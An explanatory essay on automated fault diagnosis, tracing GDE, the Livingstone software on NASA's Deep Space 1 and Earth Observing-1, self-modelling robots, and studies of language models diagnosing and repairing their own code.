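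GDE would have had more trouble with this fault because it allows for several broken parts at once. It could have paired a suspect from one test with a suspect from the other, producing at least six diagnoses that fitted every reading but named working parts as faulty. When a program finds no explanation, its user can at least tell that something is wrong with the model.

Davis saw that if a program considers every way that parts might affect each other, including through heat and stray electrical signals, it can blame almost anything for any symptom. But if it leaves out one kind of interaction, it can never diagnose the faults that arise that way. He suggested starting with the simplest assumptions and relaxing them in order, so that the program first considers a single failed part, later accidental connections, and eventually errors in assembly and design. He developed the approach in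 *Diagnostic Reasoning Based on Structure and Behavior* (Davis, 1984).

### Parts that fail only together

Sometimes every part passes its tests and the machine still fails. *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, by Kuhn and de Kleer, gives the example of two AND gates and an inverter connected in a row. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. With every input at 1, the final output should be 0, but it is 1. A technician tests each part separately, and each works.

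This could happen if two parts are each slightly slow but within their permitted limits, and together they delay the signal too long. Standard methods can't produce a diagnosis in this case. Reiter had proved that a diagnosis exists only if the description and the observations can both be true, and here they can't be, whichever parts we assume are broken.

Kuhn and de Kleer thought NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander this way. When one of its legs unfolded, the jolt produced a brief signal in a touch sensor, which the software treated as a landing, and it shut off the engines about 40 metres up. Separate models of the leg and the sensor could both have been accurate without including the leg's effect on the sensor.

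They proposed adding groups of parts to the list of things that can be faulty. The program can diagnose a group as faulty only after ruling out a fault in each of its members. In the three-part example, their method avoids the contradiction and returns the three possible pairs, including the right one. The technician would still have to find out which pair was at fault and how the two parts affected each other. Three parts form four groups of two or more, but 40 parts form about a trillion, so the program adds groups only as needed.

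Engineers can instead list particular structural faults in advance. De Kleer and Williams noted that GDE could treat "there is no short circuit here" as an assumption that might be false, just like "this multiplier works". However, in *Modeling when Connections are the Problem*, de Kleer explained that most programs that model connections allow for a broken connection but not for two that have joined, such as pipes that leak into each other. Including those cases could make the number of possibilities grow exponentially and require a much more detailed model.

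In *Dynamic domain abstraction through meta-diagnosis*, he also proposed applying the same method to the model's own simplifications. If the readings contradict the model, the program looks for the simplifying assumption it has to give up. This helps when somebody has written that assumption down, but it is harder to see how a program could identify an assumption its designers didn't know they had made.

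### Three hydraulic lines in one compartment

A missing cause can also lead a program to assign a high probability to a wrong conclusion about what still works. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic lines that pass through the same compartment, each with its own pressure gauge. For illustration, assume that on any flight each line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and each gauge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly showing zero. All three gauges now read zero.

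A program that treats these failures as independent has two explanations for each reading, and a bad gauge is ten times as likely as a failed line. It therefore gives each line a 1 in 11 chance of really having failed. The chance that all three have failed is

(1/11)³ = 1/1,331, or about 0.08%.

The program would calculate a probability of more than 99.9% that the aircraft still had some hydraulic power, and so would repeat the Apollo 13 controllers' first mistake.

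Now add a single event that cuts all three lines at once, with a chance of 1 in 10 million per flight. The chance of getting three zero readings from independent failures is about

(0.0001 + 0.001)³ ≈ 0.0000000013.

The shared event has a probability of 0.0000001, which is 75 times as large. If the model included this event, the program would assign a probability of almost 99% to all three lines having failed.

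The engineers do not need an accurate estimate of how often such an event happens. Even with a guess 100 times too low, the program would still give a 43% chance that all the lines were gone, which is high enough to make the crew check. The engineers only need to notice that the lines share a space and allow for an event there that damages them all, whatever the cause. De Kleer and Williams assumed independent failures because estimating dependent ones would need "voluminous data", but in a case like this a rough guess is far better than leaving the event out.

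Other evidence could correct the program's mistake. If the aircraft stops responding to its controls, as United 232 did, the gauges are probably right. A program whose model lacks the shared event would then conclude that the three lines had failed separately, which should happen about once in a trillion flights. That diagnosis would be right about the loss of hydraulics, but the program would have no basis for inferring other damage in the compartment.

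A diagnosis program that is ready for out-of-envelope failures should warn the user that its model may be missing something when its best explanation has a probability of one in a trillion. GDE's ranking cannot do this, because it only compares the listed explanations with one another and scales their probabilities to add up to 100%.

### Robots that relearned how to walk

If the model may be wrong, a machine could learn a new one after the damage. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson did this with a four-legged robot that had no built-in plan of how its parts fitted together. The robot moved, recorded how its body tilted, and generated several models of itself that could explain the tilt. It then chose the next movement for which the models' predictions differed most, for much the same reason that GDE measures *X* first. After several rounds, it used the best model to work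 out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a way to limp.

This robot could relearn its own structure, whereas GDE has to be given the structure of the machine it diagnoses. But the robot's structure was simple, and the researchers had chosen the building blocks for its models. If those building blocks didn't include a severed hydraulic line, the robot would find one as hard to represent as GDE would.

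In 2015, Antoine Cully and his colleagues went further with a six-legged robot that adapted to damage without determining which leg was damaged or how. Beforehand, a computer simulated an enormous number of ways for the robot to walk and stored about 13,000 good ones that used the legs differently. After the researchers damaged its legs, the robot tried a promising gait, measured how fast it moved, and updated its speed estimates for similar gaits. It usually took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked.

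The robot could try bad gaits because the worst result was usually that it moved slowly or fell over, and it was safe between attempts. A pilot who tries bad throttle settings close to the ground may not get another chance. The robot also needed a clear check signal, its own speed, to see which gaits worked.

Even so, the approach suits some emergencies better than diagnosis does. The simulations modeled an undamaged robot rather than each kind of damage, but the stored gaits varied so much that at least one was likely to work with whatever parts still functioned. Engineers could prepare a similar collection of ways to fly a damaged aircraft, though the aircraft would need to choose one without trying the dangerous ones.

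### Language models that write the diagnostic model

Consistency-based diagnosis needs an accurate model of the machine, and writing one by hand takes experts a long time. Language models can speed this up. In *Using Multi-Modal LLMs to Create Models for Fault Diagnosis*, Merkelbach, Diedrich and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the piping diagrams of three systems from a standard benchmark and had it write equations for each. Conventional diagnosis software could then use these equations to find faults in all three. They called the method promising but reported "significant drawbacks".

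In a follow-up, Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues (2025), in *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?*, had three OpenAI models, 4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, do more of the reasoning themselves. The models had to find sets of equations with one more equation than unknowns, because the extra equation provides a check. In the multiplier circuit, for example, the equations for M1, M2 and A1 contain two unknown values, *X* and *Y*. Eliminating both leaves

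first input × third input + second input × fourth input = *F*.

With Reiter's inputs, the left side is 12 and *F* is 10, so the check fails and M1, M2 and A1 form a conflict set. For circuits, the models then had to find the conflicts and the diagnoses. The researchers concluded that the output could support effective diagnosis.

They used the multiplier circuit as an example, with different inputs. The circuit has appeared in papers and courses since the 1980s, so its four diagnoses could have been in a language model's training data. A correct answer for an unfamiliar circuit would be better evidence that the model can reason about faults. All three OpenAI models are also out of date, and current ones would probably do better.

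A conventional program can calculate hitting sets reliably, so there is little reason to have a language model do it. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026) divides the work between the two. A language model read the technical documents for an emergency cooling system at a decommissioned nuclear reactor and built a diagram linking the system's purpose to the functions it must perform, and those functions to pumps, valves and other parts. Ordinary software then traced the effects of a failure through the diagram, while the language model only interpreted the user's questions and chose which software tool to run.

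The researchers reported that repeated runs of the method reconstructed the system consistently. They also warned that a missing part or a wrong link in the diagram would lead to a wrong diagnosis, so experts still need to check the result. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025), which describes a similar method for a smaller system, notes that its test questions were typical of what experts ask and may not have included unusual cases.

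Marandi and colleagues argue that a diagram based on functions can cover failures that nobody anticipated, because it does not depend on a list of events. This is also the appeal of GDE, and both approaches have the same limit. Technical documents describe the connections that the designers intended, so a language model that copies the documents perfectly will also copy their omissions. For example, the documents may not mention that three hydraulic lines run past the same engine.

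A language model might do better than the documents if it also had drawings of the physical layout. Its training data describes many kinds of accident, so it could suggest what an explosion, leak or fire might do in each compartment. If readings during an emergency contradicted the model of the machine, it could also suggest a connection missing from that model. A program like GDE could then check whether the suggestion fits all the readings, although a suggestion that fits can still be wrong.

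The four projects started from design information, not from a failure that contradicted it, so they provide little evidence about this use. Researchers could test it by giving a language model the plans of a machine and asking which single events would disable all its backups. The machine would need a hidden weakness, shared by its backups, that had never been described in print. This excludes the DC-10, because accounts of the Sioux City crash are in any current model's training data. Researchers would have to count both false alarms and discoveries.

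## Remote Agent: a spacecraft program that could not diagnose itself

In May 1999 NASA put a program called Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a spacecraft that was testing new technology on its way to an asteroid. Remote Agent was based on the same method as GDE. It dealt with all four faults that its developers simulated, but a real fault in its own code stopped it partway through the test, and people on the ground had to find the cause.

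### Planner, executive and Livingstone

Controllers usually send a spacecraft a long list of commands with exact times. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes Remote Agent, a program that took goals instead, such as running the ion engine for no more than 12 hours. Its planner took 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's slow processor to turn the goals into a schedule of tasks. Its executive broke each task into commands and sent them. A third component, Livingstone, tracked the state of the hardware and proposed repairs.

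Suppose the executive sends a command to turn off a switch. Livingstone sees the command and uses its model to predict that the sensors should show no current. Other software sorts the real readings into a few categories, such as zero and non-zero. A reading of 0.3 amps counts as non-zero, which contradicts the prediction, so Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of component states that fits both the commands and the readings. The best explanation may be that the switch is still on.

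The executive then requests a way to turn the switch off. Livingstone searches the same model for the least demanding set of commands that would do it and returns the first one it finds, which in this case sends the "off" command again. The cycle repeats with the new readings.

The model had 57 components, each with a short list of possible states. A switch had seven, including on, off, stuck on and stuck off. These states could combine in about 3 × 10³⁰ ways, so Livingstone used contradictions to narrow the search, as GDE did.

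The states were deliberately coarse. A switch can stick because its driver circuit has failed or because too much current has welded it shut, but the response is the same, so the model did not distinguish between the two causes. Livingstone could therefore handle a failure whose cause was new, as long as its effects were familiar.

Repairs could have side effects. On Deep Space 1, one electronics board controlled both the direction of the engine nozzle and the angle of the solar panels. Restarting the board to fix the engine would also interrupt control of the panels, so when the executive requested a repair, it had to include what the rest of the plan needed.

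If every repair failed, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby mode and requested a new plan from the planner. This worked because Deep Space 1 could coast safely in standby for the hour or more that planning took.

### A state called "unknown"

Like Sherlock, Livingstone gave nearly every component an "unknown" state in addition to its listed states, so it could conclude that a valve had failed in a way nobody had foreseen.

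But Livingstone had no basis for proposing a repair to a component in the unknown state. It found repairs by looking for commands that would move a component from its present state to a better one. The model predicted, for example, that a reset would restore an electronics unit that had stopped responding, but it made no predictions about how commands would affect a component in the unknown state. Livingstone could only look for a way to do without that component, if the spacecraft had one.

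The three power buses, which distribute electricity, had no failure state, not even "unknown". The developers considered such a failure "too fatal and remote to involve in diagnosis". If a bus had failed, Livingstone could only have diagnosed faults in the switches and sensors connected to it. Leaving out bus failures is the same mistake as leaving out a single event that cuts three hydraulic lines.

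### Four simulated failures

The developers could not count on anything breaking during the test, so they fed Remote Agent false sensor readings to simulate failures. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues note in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that these failures appeared real to the software.

On the first day, 17 May, the camera's power switch seemed to be stuck on. The executive tried repeatedly to turn it off, following Livingstone's suggestions, until Livingstone classified the switch as permanently stuck. The planner then made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera would keep using.

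The other three failures came on 21 May, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission. An electronics unit stopped communicating, and Remote Agent reset it. A sensor gave a false reading, and Livingstone correctly attributed this to a fault in the sensor rather than in the device it was measuring.

In the last test, a thruster valve seemed to be stuck closed. Livingstone inferred from the way the spacecraft was turning that one of two valves had failed, but could not determine which. It recommended switching to a control mode that used different thrusters, which would work whichever valve had failed.

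All four failures were inside the design envelope. The developers had given each one a state in the model and rehearsed the responses on the ground. The test showed that the software could carry out these responses in space without help, which no spacecraft software of this kind had done before. It did not measure how well Livingstone would handle a failure its developers had not anticipated.

### The engine that stayed on

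Remote Agent took control just after 11 a.m. on Monday, 17 May. At about 7 a.m. the next day, the team noticed that the program had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. The spacecraft was in no danger, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. By then the test had met about 70% of its objectives.

The cause was a timing error between two threads, which are sequences of instructions that take turns on a processor. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reconstruct it from the code. The first thread repeated three steps:

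1. Check a counter to see whether a new signal has arrived from the second thread.
2. If not, sleep until the next signal.
3. After waking, send a signal to the second thread.

In flight, the second thread sent its signal between steps 1 and 2. The counter went up, but the first thread had already checked it. The signal could wake only a sleeping thread, so it had no effect, and the first thread then went to sleep. The second thread was waiting for a signal that the first would send only after waking, so neither could continue. Programmers call this a deadlock, and they can prevent it by making steps 1 and 2 a "critical section", which other threads cannot interrupt.

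Livingstone was still running, but it found no contradiction between the sensor readings and what the executive's commands should have produced. The executive had sent no command to stop the engine, so the model predicted that the engine would keep running, and it did.

The team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing this bug. If the flight had been another run under the same conditions, that record would put the chance of failure below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. But the flight conditions were different. Havelund and colleagues point out that thread timing is very sensitive to the computer's operating system and to whatever else is running on it. Tests of the planner had also assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn towards a target, when some turns took more than an hour.

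### How people found the bug

JPL gave Remote Agent much of the credit, saying it had provided "all the clues". One of Remote Agent's developers said it had supplied a list of possible reasons for the bug. The technical account by Nayak and colleagues mentions no such list and describes people diagnosing the bug.

The team relied on the software's records. Remote Agent sent a message to the ground for each significant event, including each step of the plan and each exchange between its parts. The team could tell from these messages that the program was still running, had not abandoned the plan, and had not simply failed to send one command. They concluded that it must have stopped executing the plan in some way they had not anticipated. They used the executive's low-level commands, which still worked, to get more information, and then ended the run. By late afternoon they had traced the failure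 to the missing critical section.

A display that tracked the plan's progress also sometimes showed the wrong state because it could not account for lost messages.

That night the team designed and tested a six-hour scenario covering the remaining objectives, along with a correction to the code. The mission's managers approved the scenario but refused the correction because the team had not tested it enough. This was probably the better choice. The deadlock was unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team had prepared a way to meet most of the objectives if it did. Nobody knew how likely the correction was to introduce a new bug, or whether the team could recover from one. On Friday, 21 May, Remote Agent ran the scenario with the original bug still in place and met the remaining objectives.

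### The same mistake two years earlier

In 1997, NASA researchers had found an almost identical error in another part of the executive. They used a model checker called SPIN, which checks every order in which a program's threads could take turns, while ordinary testing covers only the orders that happen to occur.

The researchers first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which took about 12 person-weeks. Each SPIN check then took 20 seconds or less. SPIN helped them find five errors that the developers acknowledged testing would probably have missed. In one, a thread checked for new events, found none, and missed an event that arrived just before it went to sleep. The researchers recommended a critical section to prevent this.

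After the check, the developers wrote the code that later failed in flight. Nobody checked this code in the same way, because the researchers had been asked to evaluate the method and did not have the resources to verify the whole program.

After the flight, the same group spent a weekend trying to find the bug without being told where it was. One team read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second team built a model from those lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. The researchers already knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997, so their success is better evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion than that it can find a bug without hints.

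### What the model left out

In a real failure during Friday's run, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost somewhere between the spacecraft's ordinary software and Remote Agent, so Livingstone's record of the engine no longer matched its actual state. The mismatch turned out to be harmless. The developers had known that a lost message could cause this. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented it, but they had considered that unnecessary for an experiment.

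Remote Agent had two real failures in flight, both in software. Livingstone's model contained only the spacecraft's hardware and its motion. A diagnosis program cannot find a fault in something its model leaves out, and such models usually leave out the program itself. The unknown state does not help, because it applies only to components in the model.

The developers could have added the executive to the list. If the model had included the deadline for the executive's command to stop the engine, Livingstone could have detected that the command was late. But nothing would then have checked Livingstone, and a program cannot report a fault that stops it from running, no matter how much of itself it models.

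Something outside the program has to detect a failure like this, and it can be very simple. A timer that raises an alarm when a step of the plan is overdue would have caught the deadlock without needing any information about threads. The check has to measure progress, because a program can keep running without getting anything done. Remote Agent's parts already sent regular messages, but these only showed that the parts were running.

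### Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing-1

In 2004 NASA tested Livingstone 2, the successor to Livingstone, on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. Livingstone followed only one explanation at a time, according to NASA Tech Briefs (2007), while Livingstone 2 kept several and could return to one it had ranked lower.

*Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and colleagues, gives an example. A sensor indicated that a camera cover was not fully open when it should have been. Either the sensor had failed or the cover had stuck partway. Later the satellite commanded the cover to close, and a different sensor showed it fully closed. A stuck cover could not have closed, so Livingstone 2 rejected that explanation and kept the explanation that the first sensor had failed.

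Another simulated fault stopped the data recorder from recording. Livingstone 2 diagnosed an unknown fault in the recorder's software. From that diagnosis, the operators would have known to examine the software but not which repair to try.

Livingstone 2 passed 16 of its 17 tests, as Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment*. In the test it failed, the satellite switched a component on and off again before the first reading arrived. Livingstone 2 received only the final "off" reading, which matched its prediction, so it did not detect the fault.

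Livingstone 2 then monitored the satellite for at least 143 days. Its model covered only the cameras and the recorder, and neither had a real fault in that time, so the monitoring gave no evidence about how well it diagnosed real failures. It produced false alarms on two of the runs. In one case, the satellite's processor was overloaded, and Livingstone 2 received the report of a command after the report of the command's effect, so a motor seemed to have received power without a command. The motor was fine, and Livingstone 2 had reasoned correctly from the information it received. The fault was in the software that supplied that information, and this software was again missing from the model.

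The same report lists weaknesses that would matter more in an emergency. Livingstone 2 could not identify a fault that spreads, such as a turbine blade that breaks off and damages nearby parts. It did not estimate how serious a fault was or how long the operators had to respond. It also kept reporting a fault until someone shut the program down, except that it cleared the diagnosis if so many parts failed at once that its search ran out of explanations. This might have happened after an explosion like the one on Apollo 13.

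Remote Agent's developers argued that such software might have saved Mars Polar Lander from its false touchdown signal. With a model that included altitude, the software would have detected a contradiction, because the spacecraft could not be on the ground and still well above it. The software would not have needed to know that a landing leg had caused the signal.

This is a good argument for checking readings against each other, but it relies on hindsight. NASA's engineers had written a requirement to ignore the touchdown sensors until the lander was below 40 metres. It never reached the people who specified the software, and the same mistake could have kept altitude out of a diagnostic model. The diagnosis might also have come too late during a landing. On Earth Observing-1, Livingstone 2 waited between 8 and 40 seconds for readings after a command, partly because the processor was so busy.

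### Why few spacecraft adopted it

Kurien and R-Moreno (2008), who had helped to fly both versions of Livingstone, asked in *Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* why software like it had not delivered the benefits they expected. Kurien and Moreno (2010) reported in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft* that no spacecraft project had adopted Livingstone in operations or, as far as they knew, any other model-based diagnosis program.

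Part of the reason was that the existing protection was cheap and usually good enough. Earth Observing-1 checked individual readings against fixed limits. If the battery's charge fell below 85%, the satellite warned its operators. Below 70%, it turned off equipment and went into a safe mode. A second set of checks in the power system acted if the first did not.

These checks could not distinguish a failed battery from a failed sensor. One power fault could set off so many of them that the operators' display lit up "like a Christmas tree". But engineers could read and test each check separately, and turn it off if it gave false alarms. The response also did not depend on the cause, so a satellite that turns off equipment when its battery runs low is protected even against causes nobody has thought of, as long as it can wait safely for people to find them.

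Waiting for controllers on the ground to fix a problem can use up mission time. On 6 May 1999, before Remote Agent took over, Deep Space 1 put itself into a safe mode because of another problem, and its controllers needed about a week to recover fully. That delay, along with the asteroid preparation it had pushed back, cut Remote Agent's test time from three weeks to one.

Kurien and Moreno proposed a way to weigh such costs. For a mission that has already flown, they would estimate the most that a perfect diagnosis program could have saved, and then allow for everything that has to happen before a real one saves anything. Suppose, for illustration, that a mission has a 30% chance of a serious fault. The program's model covers half of such faults, half of those have a repair that the spacecraft can carry out, and in a fifth of those cases the ordinary safe mode and the ground team would not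 have been enough. The chance that the program saves the mission is then

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

But the mission has to pay for the program and accept the risk that a false alarm triggers a harmful repair. NASA spent about $8 million developing Remote Agent. The test on Earth Observing-1 cost $500,000, according to the news report *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches*, but it used existing software and covered only the imaging system.

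The last factor in the sum depends most on the mission. Livingstone's developers hoped to fly it on a proposed Jupiter orbiter that would be out of contact with the ground for 40 days at a time. Engineers had also prepared versions of Livingstone 2 for two experimental space vehicles, the X-34 and the X-37, but NASA cancelled both.

*Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Spacecraft* (Djebko, Puppe and Kayal, 2019) later applied the method to a smaller spacecraft, SONATE, a satellite made of three small cubes. *Assurance of Model-Based Fault Diagnosis Techniques*, by Chung, Nikora and colleagues at JPL, examined how a mission could establish that a diagnostic model was correct and complete. Completeness is harder to establish than correctness, because engineers have to find the parts missing from the model as well as test the ones it contains.

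## Language models repairing their own code

When Remote Agent stalled, people had to read its records, find the bug and write a fix. A language model can now attempt all of these steps for a program it wrote. Researchers call this self-repair and can measure it well because a computer can run thousands of attempts and count the successes.

Each bug is also a small unforeseen failure. Nobody knows in advance which mistake the model will make, so nobody can prepare a response.

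### Write, test, explain, try again

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. Self-repair usually goes like this:

1. The model writes a program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program on tests with known answers. Given 5, 5 and 3, the function should return 3, but it returns 5.
3. The model reads the program and the error message and explains what went wrong. Here, the program sorted the list and took the second item without removing duplicates.
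4. The model writes a new version, and the software runs the tests again.

The wrong output is the symptom, the missing step is the fault, and the explanation is the diagnosis. The tests provide the check signal, which is outside evidence that an output is right or wrong. The loop ends when the program passes every test or the model runs out of attempts.

### Repair against a fresh attempt

A model that can repair its program will usually do better than one that gets a single attempt. But a language model's output is partly random, so a second attempt might succeed even if the model learned nothing from the first. A fair comparison gives repairing a program and starting over the same number of calls to the model.

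Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. Three independent attempts then produce at least one success with probability

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657.

The model could instead use its three calls for one attempt, one explanation and one repair. If the repair works with probability *r*, the chance of success is 0.3 + 0.7*r*. This beats 0.657 only if *r* is above 0.357/0.7, or 51%. If the model explains and repairs in a single call, the repair replaces only one fresh attempt and has to succeed more than 30% of the time.

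This calculation assumes all tasks are equally hard, which overstates the benefit of fresh attempts. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 30%, but three fresh attempts now solve only 47% of the tasks, and a repair does better if it works more than 24% of the time. A good diagnosis is most valuable when a model keeps making the same mistake, because that is when fresh attempts help least.

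*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with writing fresh ones, using equal compute, for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. The gains from repair were often small and sometimes absent. Starting from varied programs helped more than repairing a few programs many times. On one set of problems, GPT-4 did about 5% better than with fresh attempts alone when it wrote ten programs and repaired each one once, but 3% worse when it wrote two programs and tried ten repairs on each.

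The researchers suspected that poor explanations were holding the models back, so they asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4 then wrote repairs based either on these explanations or on its own. Its repairs passed the tests 33% of the time with its own explanations and 53% of the time with the programmers'. On the hardest problems, the rates were 4% and 15%.

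GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers sometimes wrote that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. An agent that never expresses doubt would be hard to use in an emergency, because its operators could not tell whether a diagnosis was certain enough to act on.

### What newer models do with an error message

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, all newer than those of 2023, up to five attempts at each of 421 short programming problems. Every model improved, by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set of problems and by 16 to 30 on the other. Most of the gain came from the first two repairs.

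Not all of the improvement came from diagnosing errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the most on one set partly because the testing software sometimes could not separate the code from the reasoning in the model's first answers.

The repair rate depended on the kind of error. On the first set, the models repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran normally and gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name practically identifies the fault, while a wrong answer doesn't show what caused it. Failures outside a design envelope are usually more like wrong answers.

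Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh attempts for four of the models. Fresh attempts did better for the smallest model, by 80% to 77%. Repair tied for one of the larger models, did better for the other two, and used less text for all four. The fresh attempts used a more random setting than the repairs, so the differences may not be due only to the method.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the effect of the error message from the effect of trying again. Three small models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, got up to eight retries on 378 problems. In some runs, they started over. In others, they saw their failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, with the test results, or with the test results and an instruction to work out the cause first. The table gives the share of problems solved.

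| What the model saw when retrying | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original task | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and a notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to find the cause | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Giving models the test results made no measurable difference compared with telling them only that their program had failed, and showing them the failed program made the two smaller models do worse. Verma attributes the decline to anchoring. Models that saw their old program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started over. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly fitted each new reading to their first explanation.

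Anchoring harmed performance less in better models, whose failed programs were closer to being correct. This fits Arimbur's result that repair starts to outperform fresh attempts as models improve.

A study of somewhat larger models seems to contradict this. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, used failing tests to identify the most suspicious lines of a program and had the models rewrite only those lines. About 4% of these edits succeeded, compared with 10% of fresh attempts, but in nearly half of the edits the model put back exactly the lines the software had removed. The result is stronger evidence against narrow patches than against having a model explain the error and rewrite the whole program.

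Repair did better on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) reports that allowing one repair solved more theorems than fresh attempts alone in the same time. Further repairs added very little.

### How much evidence to show the model

A crashed program can leave behind far more than an error message, such as the value of every variable when it failed. In *TraceGate*, Schuler, Mate and colleagues tested software that records this information and learns how much of it to show the model before each repair.

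On 203 faulty programs, always showing the full record led to 163 successful repairs. Showing only selected evidence led to an average of 169 over five runs, and the full record used 22% more text. The gain is small, but all five runs with selected evidence did better than the one run with the full record.

The best choice also depended on the model. Showing the full record was more closely associated with success in the largest of the three models tested than in the two smaller ones. Designers therefore can't assume that the same evidence will suit every agent. A display that showed every fault it detected also suited the pilots of Qantas 32 poorly.

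The software also fixed about a fifth of the programs that existing repair methods had failed to fix in two attempts. Some of these successes may have come from the extra attempts, since rerunning one of the existing methods turned 5.7% of cases from failures into successes.

### Repairs that succeed by luck

An agent that succeeds on its second try may not have fixed anything. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in groups of agents working together on web tasks, such as finding information or changing a setting on a site. They collected 536 failed runs and tried several ways to rescue them.

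Restarting the task from the beginning, up to three times, rescued 6.9% of the runs. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer before restarting rescued only 4.3%, and adding a separate critic rescued 3.7%. The researchers then tried a more precise method, which replayed the recorded run up to a step with visible signs of trouble and told the agents what seemed to be wrong. This rescued 20.2% with a single try. Intervening at a random step rescued 3.7%, so replaying part of the run was not enough by itself.

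Jha found that fresh attempts worked better than targeted edits, while Luan and colleagues found the opposite. Task length may explain the difference. A model can easily rewrite a short function from scratch, but starting over on a long task discards correct steps and creates new chances to fail.

One of the rescued runs succeeded by luck rather than repair. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never found the weather records. In a rerun, they answered 30%, which was correct, but admitted that this came from general patterns.

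A run can also succeed by luck. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. An operator who sees a system recover after an agent's repair should therefore be slow to conclude that the fault is gone.

### Second thoughts without a check signal

In all of these experiments, the researchers could tell whether the final answer was right. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed the outside feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked models a question, told them to review their answer, and then had them answer again.

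The models got worse after two rounds of review. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89% on school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5 fell from 76% to 42% on multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The size of the drop depended on the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo lost only half a percentage point with the gentlest wording, but none of the tested prompts produced a gain.

Huang and colleagues showed that the large improvements from self-correction reported in earlier studies depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% on the same multiple-choice questions.

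Much of that rise could come from elimination. With five options per question, a model that is told its answer is wrong and then guesses at random from the remaining options, up to twice, will correct half of its mistakes on average. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's score from 76% to 88%. Most of the improvement came from the check signal, and the model's review of its own reasoning may have contributed very little.

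More recent results are less discouraging. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that a small open model from OpenAI improved its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 82.5% to 84.1% by revising its answers. Accuracy reached 85.1% with a rule for deciding which revisions to accept.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li, which found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors unaided than stronger models did. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain tend to be deeper. An agent that rarely fails could therefore be poor at recovering when it does.

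### Breaking programs that already work

A model that looks for bugs without tests can also damage a correct program. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) gave two small models 40 submissions, some correct and some faulty, to each of 20 programming-contest problems. The models had to find and fix bugs, then review the result, for up to 100 rounds. They had no tests to run and no record of their earlier changes.

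In one setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fixed one bug at a time in programs that were correct at the start. In each round, it broke a working program 21.6% of the time and repaired a broken one only 2% of the time.

These two rates determine whether such an agent does more good than harm. Call the repair rate *α*, the damage rate *β* and the share of programs that work *s*. A round of edits repairs (1 − *s*)*α* of the programs and damages *sβ* of them, so it helps only if

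*s* < *α*/(*α* + *β*).

With *α* = 0.02 and *β* = 0.216, the model will break more programs than it repairs if more than about 8% of them already work. Most parts of a real machine work even during an emergency, so an agent with rates like these should leave them alone.

The models did less damage when they rewrote the whole program in each round. In one such setting, which started with faulty programs, Gemini repaired 10% and damaged 7%. In some runs, the model kept making a change and then reversing it. A few of these loops alternated forever between a working program and a broken one.

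The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, that was linked to judging that a program had a bug. When they suppressed the pattern, the model stopped editing, so it neither broke working programs nor repaired faulty ones. Making an agent more cautious in this way does not help it distinguish real faults from imagined ones.

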